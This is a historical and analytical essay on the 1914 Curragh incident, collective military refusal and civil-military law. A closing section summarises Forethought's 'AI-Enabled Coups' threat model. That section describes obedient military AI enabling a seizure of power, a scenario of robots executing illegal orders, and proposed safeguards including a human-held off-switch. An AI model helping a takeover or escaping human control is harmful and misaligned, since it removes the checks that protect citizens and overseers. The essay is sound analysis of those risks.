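Mulvagh suggests that "conspiracy" might describe the officers' conduct better, although he thinks their superiors bungled so badly that the officers cannot take all the blame. Desmond Greaves, a Marxist historian of Ireland who had known Gough during the Second World War, accepted in *General Sir Hubert Gough* (1986) that the officers had disobeyed no orders, but thought that a civil court would have found "a conspiracy to disobey".

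A conspiracy requires an agreement, and there is some evidence that the Gough brothers had settled their position long before Paget spoke. Kenny (2014), in *Mutiny on the Curragh*, describes a memorandum that John Gough wrote in September 1913, after the King had him called to Buckingham Palace to explain the army's mood. John estimated that up to 60 per cent of officers would refuse to impose Home Rule on Ulster by force. He said the army would obey if the Unionists began the violence or if it only had to support the police, but an order to fire on Unionists resisting in an orderly way would test its obedience to breaking point. Hubert Gough's letter to Paget six months later made almost the same distinction. John's reasons were openly political. He said the southern Irish were disloyal, their government would be corrupt, and priests would run it.

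Judging by their messages in March 1914, the Gough brothers probably shared an opinion without having agreed to refuse together. On 19 March Hubert asked John what the devil was up. Inglis thought this question alone ruled out a deep-laid Tory plot, but a man can agree to refuse without knowing when the occasion will come. The next day's telegram is stronger evidence. Hubert had already decided, yet he asked John whether he was right, which he would hardly have needed to do if they had planned it.

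The sixty officers undoubtedly made an agreement, but they made it in a few hours, at their commander-in-chief's invitation, and reported it to him the same evening. Greaves's phrase has the same problem as "mutiny", because the officers had agreed to leave rather than to stay and disobey.

Sedition, the charge that Aikens preferred, avoids this problem because it required neither an order nor a refusal. At common law it meant, roughly, stirring up disaffection against the government. It fits some of the politicians better than the cavalry. Pearce (1960), in *Officers and Gentlemen*, quotes a letter of September 1913, six months before the incident, in which Bonar Law, the leader of the opposition, told Carson about a conversation with Churchill, a Cabinet minister. Bonar Law had warned Churchill that if the government used force in Ulster, the Conservatives would treat it as civil war and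 would urge officers "not to regard them as a real government but to ignore their orders". The government did nothing about the warning. Gollin had conduct like Bonar Law's in mind when he wrote that people had "seduced" army officers from their loyalty to the Crown.

### The charge against Wilson

Inglis quotes Ryan's verdict that Gough and his colonels were not guilty of mutiny, but that "mutiny there certainly was at the War Office", with Henry Wilson as "its salesman". Ryan nevertheless thought that people had exaggerated what Wilson achieved. He accepted that Wilson had given the opposition useful information and set junior officers a bad example, but he saw no evidence that Wilson had been decisive and thought him incapable of leading a mutiny. Inglis replied that Wilson was influential precisely because he was a go-between and not a leader.

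Ryan is right about 20 March and Inglis about 23 March. Nobody has shown that Wilson affected the answer Gough's officers gave in Ireland. In London he advised Gough to get any promise in writing and helped him word the note that French initialled. Without Wilson the officers would still have refused, but Gough might well have got no guarantee.

Cummins agrees with Ryan that Wilson was "really a mutineer", though his explanation, that Wilson was one "in his heart", would have been weak evidence at a court martial. Cummins also reports stronger evidence from the summer of 1914, when Wilson and Milner agreed that, if the government would not accept the Lords' terms for excluding Ulster, Carson should set up his provisional government and take over as many public offices as he could without bloodshed. Milner asked what the army would do. Wilson answered that if Carson's government were sitting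 in the City Hall and the army received orders to close it, "we would not go". Wilson also recorded that Douglas and Sclater, the generals who had replaced French and Ewart, did not intend to move into Ulster except to quell riots in the ordinary way.

If Wilson reported them correctly, the new head of the army and the new general in charge of discipline had taken up Gough's position within months of the order that forbade officers to bargain for it. Wilson tended to think that everyone agreed with him, so his word is not enough to prove it. His own part is much clearer, and was closer to mutiny than anything the 3rd Cavalry Brigade did. While a serving general, he was helping an opposition politician to plan how a rebel government might take over public buildings, and was assuring him that the army would not stop it.

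### The resemblance to a strike

The officers' way of applying pressure was closer to a strike than to a mutiny. They acted together, gave notice that they would withdraw their services if their duties involved coercing Ulster, and in Gough's case returned only on written terms. Unlike strikers, they offered to give up their jobs for good and did not stop work, and their brigade carried on with its ordinary duties over the weekend. The comparison also suggests that the government gave way so easily because, like an employer facing a strike, it could not replace the officers in time.

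Privates could not have used the same method. An Phoblacht (2014), the Sinn Féin newspaper, reprints a comment by the Irish socialist James Connolly, who asked readers to imagine private soldiers refusing to march against strikers. He wrote that any of them who was out of prison within twelve months "would be a lucky man". In 1920 men of the Connaught Rangers in India refused duty in protest at British policy in Ireland, and the army shot one of their leaders. Their case was more serious, because they had disobeyed orders and two of them had died in an attack on a magazine, but they also had no commander-in-chief offering them dismissal as an alternative.

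### How serious it was

Several writers who reject the word "mutiny" think the affair was at least as bad as one. Kenny thinks it was worse, and Ferriter calls it "just as bad", because it was an attempt to bring the army into politics. Blake thought it came nearer to disrupting the constitution than perhaps any other single event in two centuries. These judgements are consistent with rejecting the word, since the government lost control of its policy without any soldier having to disobey.

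Mulvagh thinks the Curragh was arguably the British government's most serious loss of control over its forces in the twentieth century, because of the rank of the people involved. Other mutinies, including the one at the Étaples base camp in France in 1917, usually involved privates and junior non-commissioned officers, whereas the Curragh involved a brigadier and his colonels. Mulvagh is wrong if the measure is how many men stopped obeying, because nobody at the Curragh did, and he himself stresses that most officers in Ireland did not openly side with Gough. But his claim is strong if the measure is what the government could no longer do afterwards. The men at Étaples had grievances about their conditions and did not stop the war, while ministers after March 1914 had to plan for Ireland without being sure of the army.

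Historians have also asked why such a serious affair had so little lasting effect. Mallinson thinks the First World War atoned for it. The Trinity historian Eunan O'Halpin, quoted by the university, blames Asquith's "supine response", which meant nobody fully debated the constitutional questions. He says the famous British mutinies became those of the Connaught Rangers and of the sailors who refused duty at Invergordon in 1931, which people attributed to discontent in the ranks rather than political manipulation higher up.

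### The lesson the left drew

Socialists began drawing conclusions within weeks. Lenin (1914), in *Constitutional Crisis in Britain*, had no doubt that the officers had mutinied, described them as landowners in revolt against Parliament, and concluded that "real class rule" lay outside it. He argued that the Liberals could have put the revolt down by appealing to the working class, but were more afraid of the workers than of the officers. *Asquith's military pickle*, an April 1914 editorial in the *Socialist Standard*, the paper of the small Socialist Party of Great Britain, called the affair a "powerful object lesson" in who really controlled the armed forces.

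Lenin got some details wrong, including the date of the guarantee, which he put two days early. He also underrated what public anger achieved, since the Cabinet disowned Seely's paragraphs the day after Labour members attacked them in the Commons. But he was right on his main point, that the government did not use that anger to enforce Home Rule in Ulster.

In the 1930s Harold Laski, a political scientist at the London School of Economics and a prominent Labour intellectual, used the Ulster crisis to argue that the ruling class might subvert a Labour government that threatened its basic interests. *The Impact of the Ulster Crisis (1912–1914) on the British Labour Party* (1973) cites two works in which he made this argument, *Democracy in Crisis* (1933) and a 1937 reply to Clement Attlee, the Labour leader. The article lists him among a few exceptions, all Marxist intellectuals.

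Woodward (1938) summarised Laski's reasoning in *The Future of Parliamentary Government*, a review of a later Laski book. Laski argued that parliamentary institutions, as they stood, represented property owners' control of the state. A party committed to collective ownership might win an election at any time, and property owners would probably not submit. Laski did not think they would act only from greed. Enough of them would sincerely believe they had a duty to resist that the result could be dictatorship or civil war. Gough's officers fit this account well, since hardly anyone who met them doubted their sincerity. Greaves thought Gough's own objection to Home Rule came from class interest rather than religious bigotry.

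The argument lasted well into the Cold War. Harvey and Hood (1959), in *The British State*, gave the "Curragh Mutiny" its own section in their chapter on the armed forces. In February 1960, when French officers in Algiers were in dispute with their government over Algeria, Pearce recalled how important the Curragh had been to Marxists of his generation when they thought about how to take power. He admitted that a younger socialist had recently dismissed it as "ancient history".

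### The replies to Laski

Blake called the allegations of Laski and others "ill-founded". The best evidence for his view comes from Fergusson's division, where some 280 officers agreed to serve a Liberal government in Ulster after Fergusson appealed to them. They came from much the same families as Gough's officers and mostly shared Gough's sympathies, so if class had decided the matter, Fergusson should not have been able to persuade them in a day. But he did so by telling them that nobody planned an attack, so they never had to choose between their class and an offensive against Ulster.

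Woodward's reply did not mention the Curragh. He thought that voters faced a choice between more change and less, rather than a single choice for or against socialism, so the final collision that Laski expected need never come. He added that one election result did not show that most people had got used to the idea of fundamental change. Cummins reached a similar conclusion about Ireland, arguing that a prudent majority does not impose what a minority finds intolerable, especially when that minority has no prospect of ever winning an election. This is sensible advice to a government, but it rewards the best-armed minority, and in 1914 the Ulster unionists were better armed than the Catholics of Tyrone.

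Some time after 1928, a reader of the *Socialist Standard* cited the Curragh as proof that the army could defy Parliament. Edgar Hardcastle replied in the Socialist Party's *Parliament and the Army* that the officers had neither mutinied nor defied Parliament. He argued that Asquith had no direct evidence that voters supported the coercion of Ulster, because he had fought the December 1910 election mainly on the House of Lords. The officers expected a Conservative government before long, so prudence alone would have been reason enough to choose dismissal. Hardcastle also thought the ministry was indecisive and never seriously meant to force the issue. He held that none of this would apply to a socialist government that had won a clear majority on socialism alone.

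Hardcastle was right that the ministry was weak, and the recalled fleet and the disowned guarantee suggest that it was also divided. A united government would probably have got the cavalry north if it had given the order without asking the officers' opinion. But the army contributed to the ministry's weakness. French had warned ministers six months earlier that the army might split, which gave them good reason to be indecisive.

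His argument about the election was also dangerous for a socialist to use, because Bonar Law had made the same one. If officers may ask whether a government has a real mandate before they obey it, they can ask the same of a socialist government, and they would probably find fault with its majority.

A fairer test of Laski's prediction came after 1945, when Attlee's government had a large majority and nationalised the coal mines and railways. The army served it without protest. Laski could have replied that the government had compensated the owners and so never pushed them far enough to show whether he was right, but he had certainly expected more trouble than there was.

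### What new evidence changed

The publication of Wilson's diary in 1927 first showed how closely he had worked with the opposition. In 1964, Fergusson's hour-by-hour reconstruction corrected the record on Paget's orders. According to The Spectator's reviewer, Fergusson exposed a document that Asquith's biographer, J. A. Spender, appeared to have deliberately falsified to suggest that Paget had received written instructions. The document had misled several writers, including the reviewer. Once historians knew it was false, they could no longer explain the ultimatum by saying that Paget had departed from clear written orders.

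In 1986 Ian Beckett edited the Army Records Society's *The Army and the Curragh Incident 1914*, which drew on private and official papers, some from archives that earlier historians had not been allowed to use. In its description of the book, the society still calls "mutiny" an error, but says the incident was one of the very few times in modern peacetime when the army "asserted itself in face of the civil power". The new papers moved attention from the quarrel between Gough and the ministers to the army as a whole and its growing fear of civil war.

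Greaves's review cites an estimate of 1 July 1914 by the military members of the Army Council that, if widespread violence broke out in Ireland, they might need the whole expeditionary force to restore order there and in Great Britain. Britain sent that force to France six weeks later. Greaves also quotes a passage on Churchill's "immediate predilection" to have the navy bombard Belfast into submission. The phrase comes from page 10 of the volume, so it is probably the editor's, not Churchill's. The documents persuaded Greaves that the officers had "a shrewd idea" of what the government might ask of them. That makes their fear more reasonable, but it does not show that they disobeyed an order, so the case for calling them mutineers was no stronger in 1986 than before.

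Later work has mostly looked at the setting. Connelly's *The army, the press and the 'Curragh incident', March 1914* (2011) studied the army's dealings with the newspapers. These matter to how the officers' act is classified, because officers who only wanted to keep their consciences clear had no need to brief editors. Ronan Fanning's *Fatal Path* (2013) places the crisis in a longer argument that force and the threat of force moved British governments over Ireland when parliamentary methods had failed. On that reading, the name given to the officers' act hardly matters, because ministers responded to the threat.

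Documents could settle some of the remaining disputes. Macready's first instructions as prospective military governor of Belfast would show whether ministers expected to act against Carson's leaders, and the police reports that Asquith refused to publish would show whether anyone planned to raid the depots. If both pointed to an offensive, Gough's officers had understood their task better than the ministers later admitted. In 1964 the Spectator's reviewer thought that only Churchill's papers or the War Office files could clear the ministers. A decade later Cummins, who could use the official biography of Churchill, reported no evidence that Churchill had tried to provoke an attack.

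The decisive evidence of conspiracy would be a letter written before 20 March in which Wilson or John Gough proposed a joint refusal to someone in the 3rd Cavalry Brigade. On mutiny, any legal advice the War Office took that weekend on whether it could charge Hubert Gough would help, because Ewart had already warned on 19 March of technical difficulties with courts martial. But that advice would only show what the army's lawyers thought in 1914. Aikens and O'Donnell, working from the same facts a century later, disagreed about the law.

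## Collective refusal as a veto: theory and later cases

Whether or not the officers of 1914 committed an offence, they deprived the government of a dependable army in Ulster without disobeying an order or pointing a weapon at anyone. Political scientists and economists have since proposed several explanations of how a refusal can do this. Lawyers, soldiers and scholars still argue over when anyone has the right to refuse in this way.

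### Intervention by omission

Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962) is mostly about coups in new and unstable states. But Finer counted as intervention any case in which soldiers use pressure to replace a civilian government's policies with their own, or to take the government's place. He held that an army can apply this pressure by acting against the government's wishes or by refusing to act when called on.

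Finer ranked military intervention at four levels. Officers who use influence try to persuade ministers through constitutional channels. Officers who use blackmail threaten a sanction, such as refusing to cooperate, unless they get their way. In displacement the army forces out one civilian government in favour of another, and in supplantment it takes power itself. By these definitions Gough's conduct on 23 March was blackmail, because he refused to return to his command without a promise about policy. It would be unfair to call his officers' answer three days earlier blackmail, since their commander-in-chief had asked them for an answer.

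Finer was interested in the cause of the Curragh incident. Samuel Huntington had argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers stay out of politics because they are absorbed in their craft. Finer replied that professionalism often pushes soldiers into politics. Officers may come to think that they serve the nation and not the government of the day, an attitude he found in Paget's remark to the cavalry about the "dirty swine of politicians". They also train to fight foreigners, dislike policing their own people, and blame politicians for using them this way. He thought this reluctance had provoked the Curragh incident, which he called the only serious clash between soldiers and the government in recent British history.

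Finer argues that an army must also believe in the supremacy of the civil power. That belief is probably necessary, but it was not sufficient in 1914. Gough conceded the principle to Ewart but still insisted the next day on the guarantee he wanted.

Finer was less convincing about Britain, which he put among the countries of "mature" political culture, where everyone would regard an attempt to coerce the lawful government as usurpation. In 1914 the leader of the opposition defended the officers and much of the Conservative press applauded them. Finer's own test helps to explain this, because a mature culture requires broad agreement on who has final authority. The parties of 1914 disagreed on whether a Commons majority could put Ulster under a Dublin parliament without another election, so officers who refused could find respectable civilians to back them.

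### Leaving, speaking and shirking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse: they leave, which he called exit, or they stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, and loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain before they do.

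In his letter of 20 March, Gough combined exit and voice. He asked Paget to define the task and said that sixty officers would leave if it meant coercing Ulster. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice because boycotters intend to return if the policy changes. That describes Gough's position in London quite well. Lord Effingham, who gave up his regiment in 1775 rather than fight the Americans, also explained his decision in writing, but his departure made no noticeable difference to the government.

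In *Armed Servants* (2003), the American political scientist Peter Feaver treated soldiers as agents whom civilian principals employ. The civilians cannot watch everything, and the soldiers know more about operations and may want something different. In Feaver's terms, soldiers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences, for example by exaggerating what an operation would cost, leaking information, appealing to other politicians or delaying. They are more likely to shirk when they disagree strongly with the policy and when they doubt that the civilians will catch and punish them.

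Wilson gave ministers the gloomiest forecasts he could and passed information to Bonar Law, and nobody caught him. Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* formally models a similar danger in dictatorships, where the security agents a ruler depends on can use their position to gain political influence at his expense.

The cavalry officers, by contrast, refused openly. They committed themselves to their answer and their brigadier counted them, so ministers could easily detect them, but punishing them was difficult.

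### A simple threshold model

Suppose a government needs a brigade for an operation, and each officer weighs his objection to the task against the harm dismissal would do him. If that harm is rated at 100, an officer who is sure to be dismissed for refusing will refuse only if his objection rates above 100 on the same scale.

Now suppose that the government has time to find only *S* replacements. It will not dismiss more officers than it can replace, since it would then lose the operation anyway. If *r* officers refuse, and *r* is greater than *S*, each one's chance of losing his commission is *S/r*. An officer will therefore refuse if his objection is greater than 100 × *S/r*.

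The table shows the result for two values of *S*. Three is the number of commanders the War Office began replacing on the night of 20 March, and twenty is roughly the number of officers on duty in one of Gough's regiments.

| Officers refusing | Objection needed if the government can replace 3 | Objection needed if it can replace 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 |
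| 30 | 10 | 67 |
| 60 | 5 | 33 |

An officer whose objection is 20 dislikes the task but would not ruin himself over it. If the government can replace only three officers, he will obey when he expects fewer than fifteen refusals and refuse when he expects more. A brigade of such men might all obey or all refuse, and either outcome would be stable, because each man would be doing what suited him given what the others did. If the government can replace twenty, he will always obey, because it would take more than a hundred refusals to protect him and the brigade had only seventy-two officers on duty. A government with a month to find replacements can therefore withstand a refusal that would defeat it if it had only a weekend.

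Replacements also have to be willing to serve. In Gough's three cavalry regiments, fifty officers preferred dismissal, and only two of the fifty-five on duty seem to have been ready to serve without conditions. If cavalry officers elsewhere had felt the same, the War Office would have had to ask about 1,375 of them to find fifty replacements, but the thirty-one cavalry regiments had fewer than 600 officers on duty if all were as strong as Gough's. In the horse artillery, five of thirteen officers were ready to serve, and at that rate the War Office would have had to ask 130 to find fifty. It could also have turned to the infantry, where Fergusson's tour suggests that many more officers would have gone. But to find out who was willing, it would have had to put Paget's question to the rest of the army.

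### What Paget's question did

Before 20 March an officer could only guess what his colleagues would do. Officers had talked about Ulster in their messes for months, but those who complained might still obey an order to march. Paget made everyone answer the same question on the same day, and Gough's officers at the Curragh answered it together in one room. At seven that evening the War Office learned, from a telegram that Cummins prints, that every officer of the 5th Lancers except two "and one doubtful" was resigning.

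The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such information can matter. He imagined a crowd of a hundred people in which one will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on. All hundred end up rioting. If the person who needs one example is replaced by someone who needs two, only one person riots, although the crowd's opinions have hardly changed. At the Curragh, Gough needed no example, and his officers knew what he had chosen before they answered. Because Paget demanded an answer from everyone, each officer also ran little risk of being the only one to speak up.

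Jehiel and Leduc's *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (2026) models a government facing a protest that people join at different times. Punishment stops deterring them once the protest is large enough. The government does best to wait but act before that point, which limits the protest's size. If people cannot see exactly how large the protest is, the government may wait longer to keep them guessing, and the protest may grow too large to deter. Ministers in 1914 had no chance to time their punishment, because sixty officers came forward in one afternoon in response to Paget's question. Had they come forward singly over several weeks, as in the American war, the War Office could have dealt with each before the next had made up his mind.

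The threshold model fits the government's behaviour better than the officers'. There is no sign that Gough's officers counted on safety in numbers. Most seem to have expected to lose their careers, and The Spectator (1914) described what they had accepted as "little short of financial ruin". Some may have hoped that a Conservative government would reinstate them, as Milner had promised Wilson over lunch, which would have made dismissal less damaging. But an officer who preferred ruin to marching on Belfast did not need fifty-nine others to join him before he refused. Their numbers mattered for the effect of the refusal, because the brigade could have gone without any one of them. The horse artillery's near-even split also suggests that officers did not rely on numbers when deciding.

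The model also predicts that the government would at least have dismissed Gough and his two colonels, since their replacements were already travelling, but it reinstated all three. Wilson and Haig had told French that punishing Gough would bring resignations in the General Staff and at Aldershot, so dismissing three men might have led many more to refuse. In effect, ministers were bargaining with officers who had not yet refused anything. A government that expects dismissals to spread refusal has a replacement capacity of nearly zero, even when some replacements are already on their way.

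A reviewer in The Spectator (1964) thought that "about the right number" of officers had resigned, enough to prevent an operation that might have led to civil war but too few to shatter the army's morale. That number depended on how many infantry officers Fergusson could persuade to stay on the Saturday. If he had failed, the government would have lost much of a division as well as a brigade.

### Models of repression

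Others have studied the same problem in countries where rulers order soldiers to fire on crowds. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (Dragu and Lupu, 2018) uses game theory to show that when opposition is strong enough, repression can become a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A soldier may find himself on the losing side if he obeys while the rest of the army stays in barracks, and he will face a court martial if he alone refuses. If soldiers expect others to disobey, they will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order.

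Dragu and Lupu called this the logic of expectations, to distinguish it from two more familiar restraints on abuse, the fear of punishment and the belief that abuse is wrong. It can restrain a government before anyone has refused. They found that it has the most potential in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. They also thought it might explain why legal rules can be especially effective there, presumably because a known rule gives each soldier reason to expect others to refuse too.

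The Army Order of 27 March 1914 makes sense in this light. It forbade asking officers hypothetical questions, so no future brigade would find out, as Gough's had, whether its officers would refuse. But French's note had been widely reported in the newspapers, and it still gave officers reason to believe that others would refuse.

*Repressive agent defections* (2019) models a leader who must rely on agents who can shirk orders to repress and who care whether he is likely to lose power. He may therefore use repression to look more secure than he is and discourage them from deserting. Asquith, by contrast, did nothing to appear stronger, even though many officers expected him to lose the next election, which made his threats less frightening.

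Soldiers' refusal is not final in any of these models, because a ruler can look for other men to coerce citizens and may create a new force to do it. Finer noted that Hitler and Himmler used the German army's dislike of police work to stop it from opposing the creation of the SS, although its generals distrusted the SS as a military rival.

### Rhodesia, 1965

The nearest British parallel is the Rhodesian crisis of 1965, although nobody refused an order. Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a self-governing British colony ruled by its white minority. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, illegally declared independence to avoid majority rule. Harold Wilson's Labour government imposed economic sanctions but did not send troops. Many people have suspected that it feared the army would not fight white Rhodesians, whom the British of the time called their "kith and kin".

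Watts (2006), in *The Rhodesian Crisis in British and International Politics, 1964-1965*, found from government papers that ministers were certainly warned about how British troops might react to intervention in Rhodesia. In June 1964 military planners advised that even an operation at the invitation of the colony's governor, with most of the Rhodesian forces cooperating, would put a "severe strain" on the troops' loyalties and morale. Planners later called the strain "almost intolerable". In January 1965 officials told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that action against Rhodesians of British origin would be "deeply repugnant to our forces". Healey wrote in his memoirs that he had reprimanded the army's professional head, Sir James Cassels, over "mutinous muttering" among senior officers. He said on television in 1999 that he had told Cassels to keep them quiet, because such talk in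 public would be mutiny or the threat of it.

There were also rumours that commanding officers had asked their subordinates whether they would fight in Rhodesia, and that many had said no and cited the Curragh. If so, those commanders had done what the Army Order of 1914 prohibited. But the historian Hew Strachan, whom Watts quotes, called the evidence largely anecdotal, since some officers who served in 1965 were certain they had been consulted and others were certain they had not. Healey told another historian in 1991 that the Curragh precedent had "not the slightest effect" on the decision. That does not quite contradict his memoirs, because he could have worried about the officers of 1965 without having the Curragh in mind.

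It is much harder to show that the warnings decided anything. Within two weeks of taking office in October 1964, ministers had ruled out intervention unless the governor asked for it and the Rhodesian regular forces cooperated. The second condition concerned the other side's willingness to fight. Ministers had many other reasons to stay out. Rhodesia had no coast, the army was already stretched by a conflict in Malaysia involving more than 50,000 British troops, the government was cutting defence spending, and by November 1965 it had a majority of one in the Commons. Before the declaration of independence, only two per cent of poll respondents favoured using force.

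Watts thinks these obstacles were smaller than ministers claimed and that force would have been the most effective policy. He also doubts that the troops were unwilling to fight, though he accepts that hard evidence is lacking. Ken Flower, who ran Rhodesian intelligence, had strong reason to find out whether they would. When the Rhodesian high commissioner in London reported that senior British officers had promised not to fight, Flower did not believe him. His service knew that some senior commanders would willingly use force, and he expected the rest to obey orders.

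The threshold model supports Watts on this point. Wilson needed perhaps one brigade at first, had more than a year to choose it, and could have picked units whose officers had no Rhodesian connections. Even if many officers had refused, he might have been able to replace them. Asquith had only a weekend, and the officers of his brigade had already refused. Because Wilson had more time, the army's reluctance, if it influenced ministers in 1965, did so only through their expectations.

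The warnings probably made an unattractive policy look worse and gave ministers a welcome reason not to act. The political scientist Adam Roberts wrote that the rumours "tended to serve as an alibi for inaction". Still, a rumoured refusal is in one respect harder to counter than a refusal by sixty named officers. In 1914 Fergusson could go to each of his units and argue with the men who were refusing, which a commander cannot do when the officers have not said anything.

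On the morning of the declaration, four Rhodesian army officers went armed to the governor, Sir Humphrey Gibbs, and offered to arrest Smith if Gibbs gave them a warrant, the reverse of the Curragh officers' refusal to act. Gibbs declined. He had consulted Flower, who thought the service chiefs were loyal to the Crown but that appealing to them would put them in an almost impossible position and might lead to bloodshed. It is therefore unknown how many Rhodesian officers would have turned against Smith if the Queen's representative had asked them.

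### Unlawful orders

Almost everyone now accepts that a soldier may refuse some orders. American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and to disobey "manifestly" unlawful ones, such as an order to kill prisoners. Courts presume that other orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one because he thinks it unlawful does so at his own risk. In 1995 an American soldier, Michael New, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia that he thought illegal. He was convicted, and the courts would not let him challenge the deployment's legality in his defense.

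Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the American rule with Germany's, under which an order must be compatible with human dignity and of "use for service". German judges have also given weight to individual conscience. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to keep working on an army software project because he feared it would assist the invasion of Iraq.

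The American rule became a national controversy in 2025. According to Fair Observer's *Who's Responsible When a Military Order Is Illegal?* (2025), six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a ninety-second video on 18 November telling service members that they must refuse illegal orders. At the time, President Trump was sending National Guard troops into American cities, and the armed forces were killing people on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs. Trump called the video "seditious behavior", punishable by death, and later withdrew the threat. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain and one of the six, to active duty and court-martial him.

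The six had stated the law correctly. Military.com made the better criticism, that they had bypassed commanders to address the troops without naming an illegal order, and might only confuse the troops. Seely's statement to the generals in December 1913 had much the same fault. Comparing the six with the opposition of 1914 is less fair, because Bonar Law had told Churchill that his party would urge officers to ignore a government's orders altogether, while the six told soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones.

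Soldiers do not find that distinction easy. Fair Observer cites a survey in which four out of five active-duty troops understood that they had to disobey illegal orders, but only 45 per cent gave shooting unarmed civilians as an example of an obviously illegal order. Asked about an order to fire into a crowd of unarmed protesters who refused to disperse, 59 per cent said that they would obey. Seely had used a very similar order, to massacre harmless demonstrators, as his example of one that no soldier need obey. The survey questions were hypothetical, and troops might behave differently if they received such an order.

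Early in 2026 the lawyer Nohle, in *Reforming Military Obedience*, argued that the American rule is too narrow. It lets soldiers consider laws that protect prisoners and civilians, but not the international ban on aggression or the constitutional limits on a president's power to start a war. Nohle asked whether soldiers could be obliged to invade Greenland, an ally's territory. She proposed giving them a legal right to refuse orders that break any of these limits, with courts judging whether they were correct. She thought discipline would survive because soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and most people are too ready to obey.

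Her proposal would help hold the government to the law, but soldiers would have to decide questions on which judges and legislators disagree. A court could rule only later, perhaps after the invasion. If many soldiers reached the same view in time, the practical result would be the same as at the Curragh, whether or not the court later agreed with them.

### Resigning over lawful policy

It is harder to justify refusing a lawful order that the officer believes is wrong. Richard Kohn, a historian of American civil-military relations, has long argued that officers should advise frankly in private and then carry out the decision. In his view, an officer's honour does not require him to leave because he finds a policy distasteful or even disastrous, and discipline would collapse if officers measured each decision against their own moral systems. Feaver reached a similar conclusion from his principal-agent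 theory, and he subtitled a 2017 article on resignation in protest *A Cure Worse Than Most Diseases*. He holds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", and that an officer who threatens to resign unless they change their minds is taking that right away.

A practical objection is also that if generals resign over policy, politicians will start choosing generals who won't, and will stop consulting those they don't trust. In a 2015 article, Jim Golby, an American officer and scholar, tried to move past the debate over resignation by concentrating on how senior officers and civilians should disagree before a decision is made.

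Defenders of resignation, such as Don Snider, a retired colonel who taught at West Point, reply that senior officers are moral agents who owe the country their professional judgement as well as their obedience. Hirschman had made a related criticism of civilian officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in office. Because they never threatened to resign, they gave up their strongest source of influence, and their colleagues learned to listen politely and continue with the policy.

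The two sides disagree less when only one person leaves. General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the American air force, retired early in 1997 after a series of disagreements, without a public campaign, and the president appointed someone else. Joy Metzler, a young air force officer who objected to American support for Israel's war in Gaza, left as a conscientious objector in April 2025. Neither departure stopped the government from doing anything. Even when a general resigns in public protest, the main effect is to inform voters, who can decide how to respond.

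Officers who resign together can stop a policy regardless of what voters want. The journalist Mark Perry reported in *Four Stars* (1989) that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in August 1967 to resign as a group over Vietnam, and that their chairman, Earle Wheeler, changed his mind overnight because he thought it would be mutiny. The story is doubtful, and chiefs who were still alive denied it. But the objection attributed to Wheeler is politically sound, if not legally. The more officers coordinate, the less their resignations resemble private acts of conscience, even if each officer is sincere.

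Asquith made a broader version of this argument in his campaign speech of April 1914. According to a report in Papers Past, he said that if officers could pick which laws to enforce, then so could their men, and so could judges, magistrates and civil servants. He overlooked how often states tolerate this in individuals. A judge who cannot in conscience hear a case can ask a colleague to take it, and the court can go on working unless every colleague also refuses.

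The Curragh incident fell on both sides of these distinctions because what the officers asked for changed over the weekend. On 20 March Home Rule was only a bill, so the government had no legal power to impose it. Soldiers could lawfully go to Ulster to protect property or help the police against armed men, and Gough's officers said they would. When they asked whether "active operations" meant more than that, their question was close to a legal one, and they offered to leave the army if they disliked the answer. The guarantee of 23 March covered the period after the bill became an Act, when an order to help enforce it would have been lawful. By then Gough was refusing a lawful policy in advance, on behalf of a group, as a condition of returning to duty.

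Under the plan to amend the Army Act, the Lords would have barred the army from Ulster until after an election. An order to march there would then have been unlawful, and officers could have refused it with Parliament's authority.

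## Whether military AI should be able to refuse, 2025 and 2026

Every government described so far needed people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that leaders may one day stop needing such people, and that a small group or even one person could then seize power in an established democracy. Armies, AI companies and their critics have since argued over whether military AI should be able to refuse an order. The writers on AI did not make the comparisons with 1914 that follow.

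### An army that never refuses

Forethought starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an illegal order. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots and drones that replaced soldiers and obeyed one person would remove this obstacle to a coup. Replacing part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

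The argument concerns machines far more capable than those of 2025, and it assumes that armed forces might deploy them without adequate safeguards. Forethought gives reasons why they might. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can plausibly insist that the machines obey him. A war or an arms race could also rush the decision. In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

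Human soldiers have been an unreliable safeguard. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by humans. The stronger claim is that a leader who has to persuade thousands of people may fail, as Asquith's ministers did, a risk that a leader who commands only obedient machines does not face.

Forethought offers these rules for military AI, which it calls preliminary:

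- Designers should train the systems to obey the law and to refuse orders to break it.
- No one person should control enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each command a small group, or need approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto them.
- Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, whose products should rest on AI from different developers.
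- More speculatively, autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection at home.
- People should hold a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.
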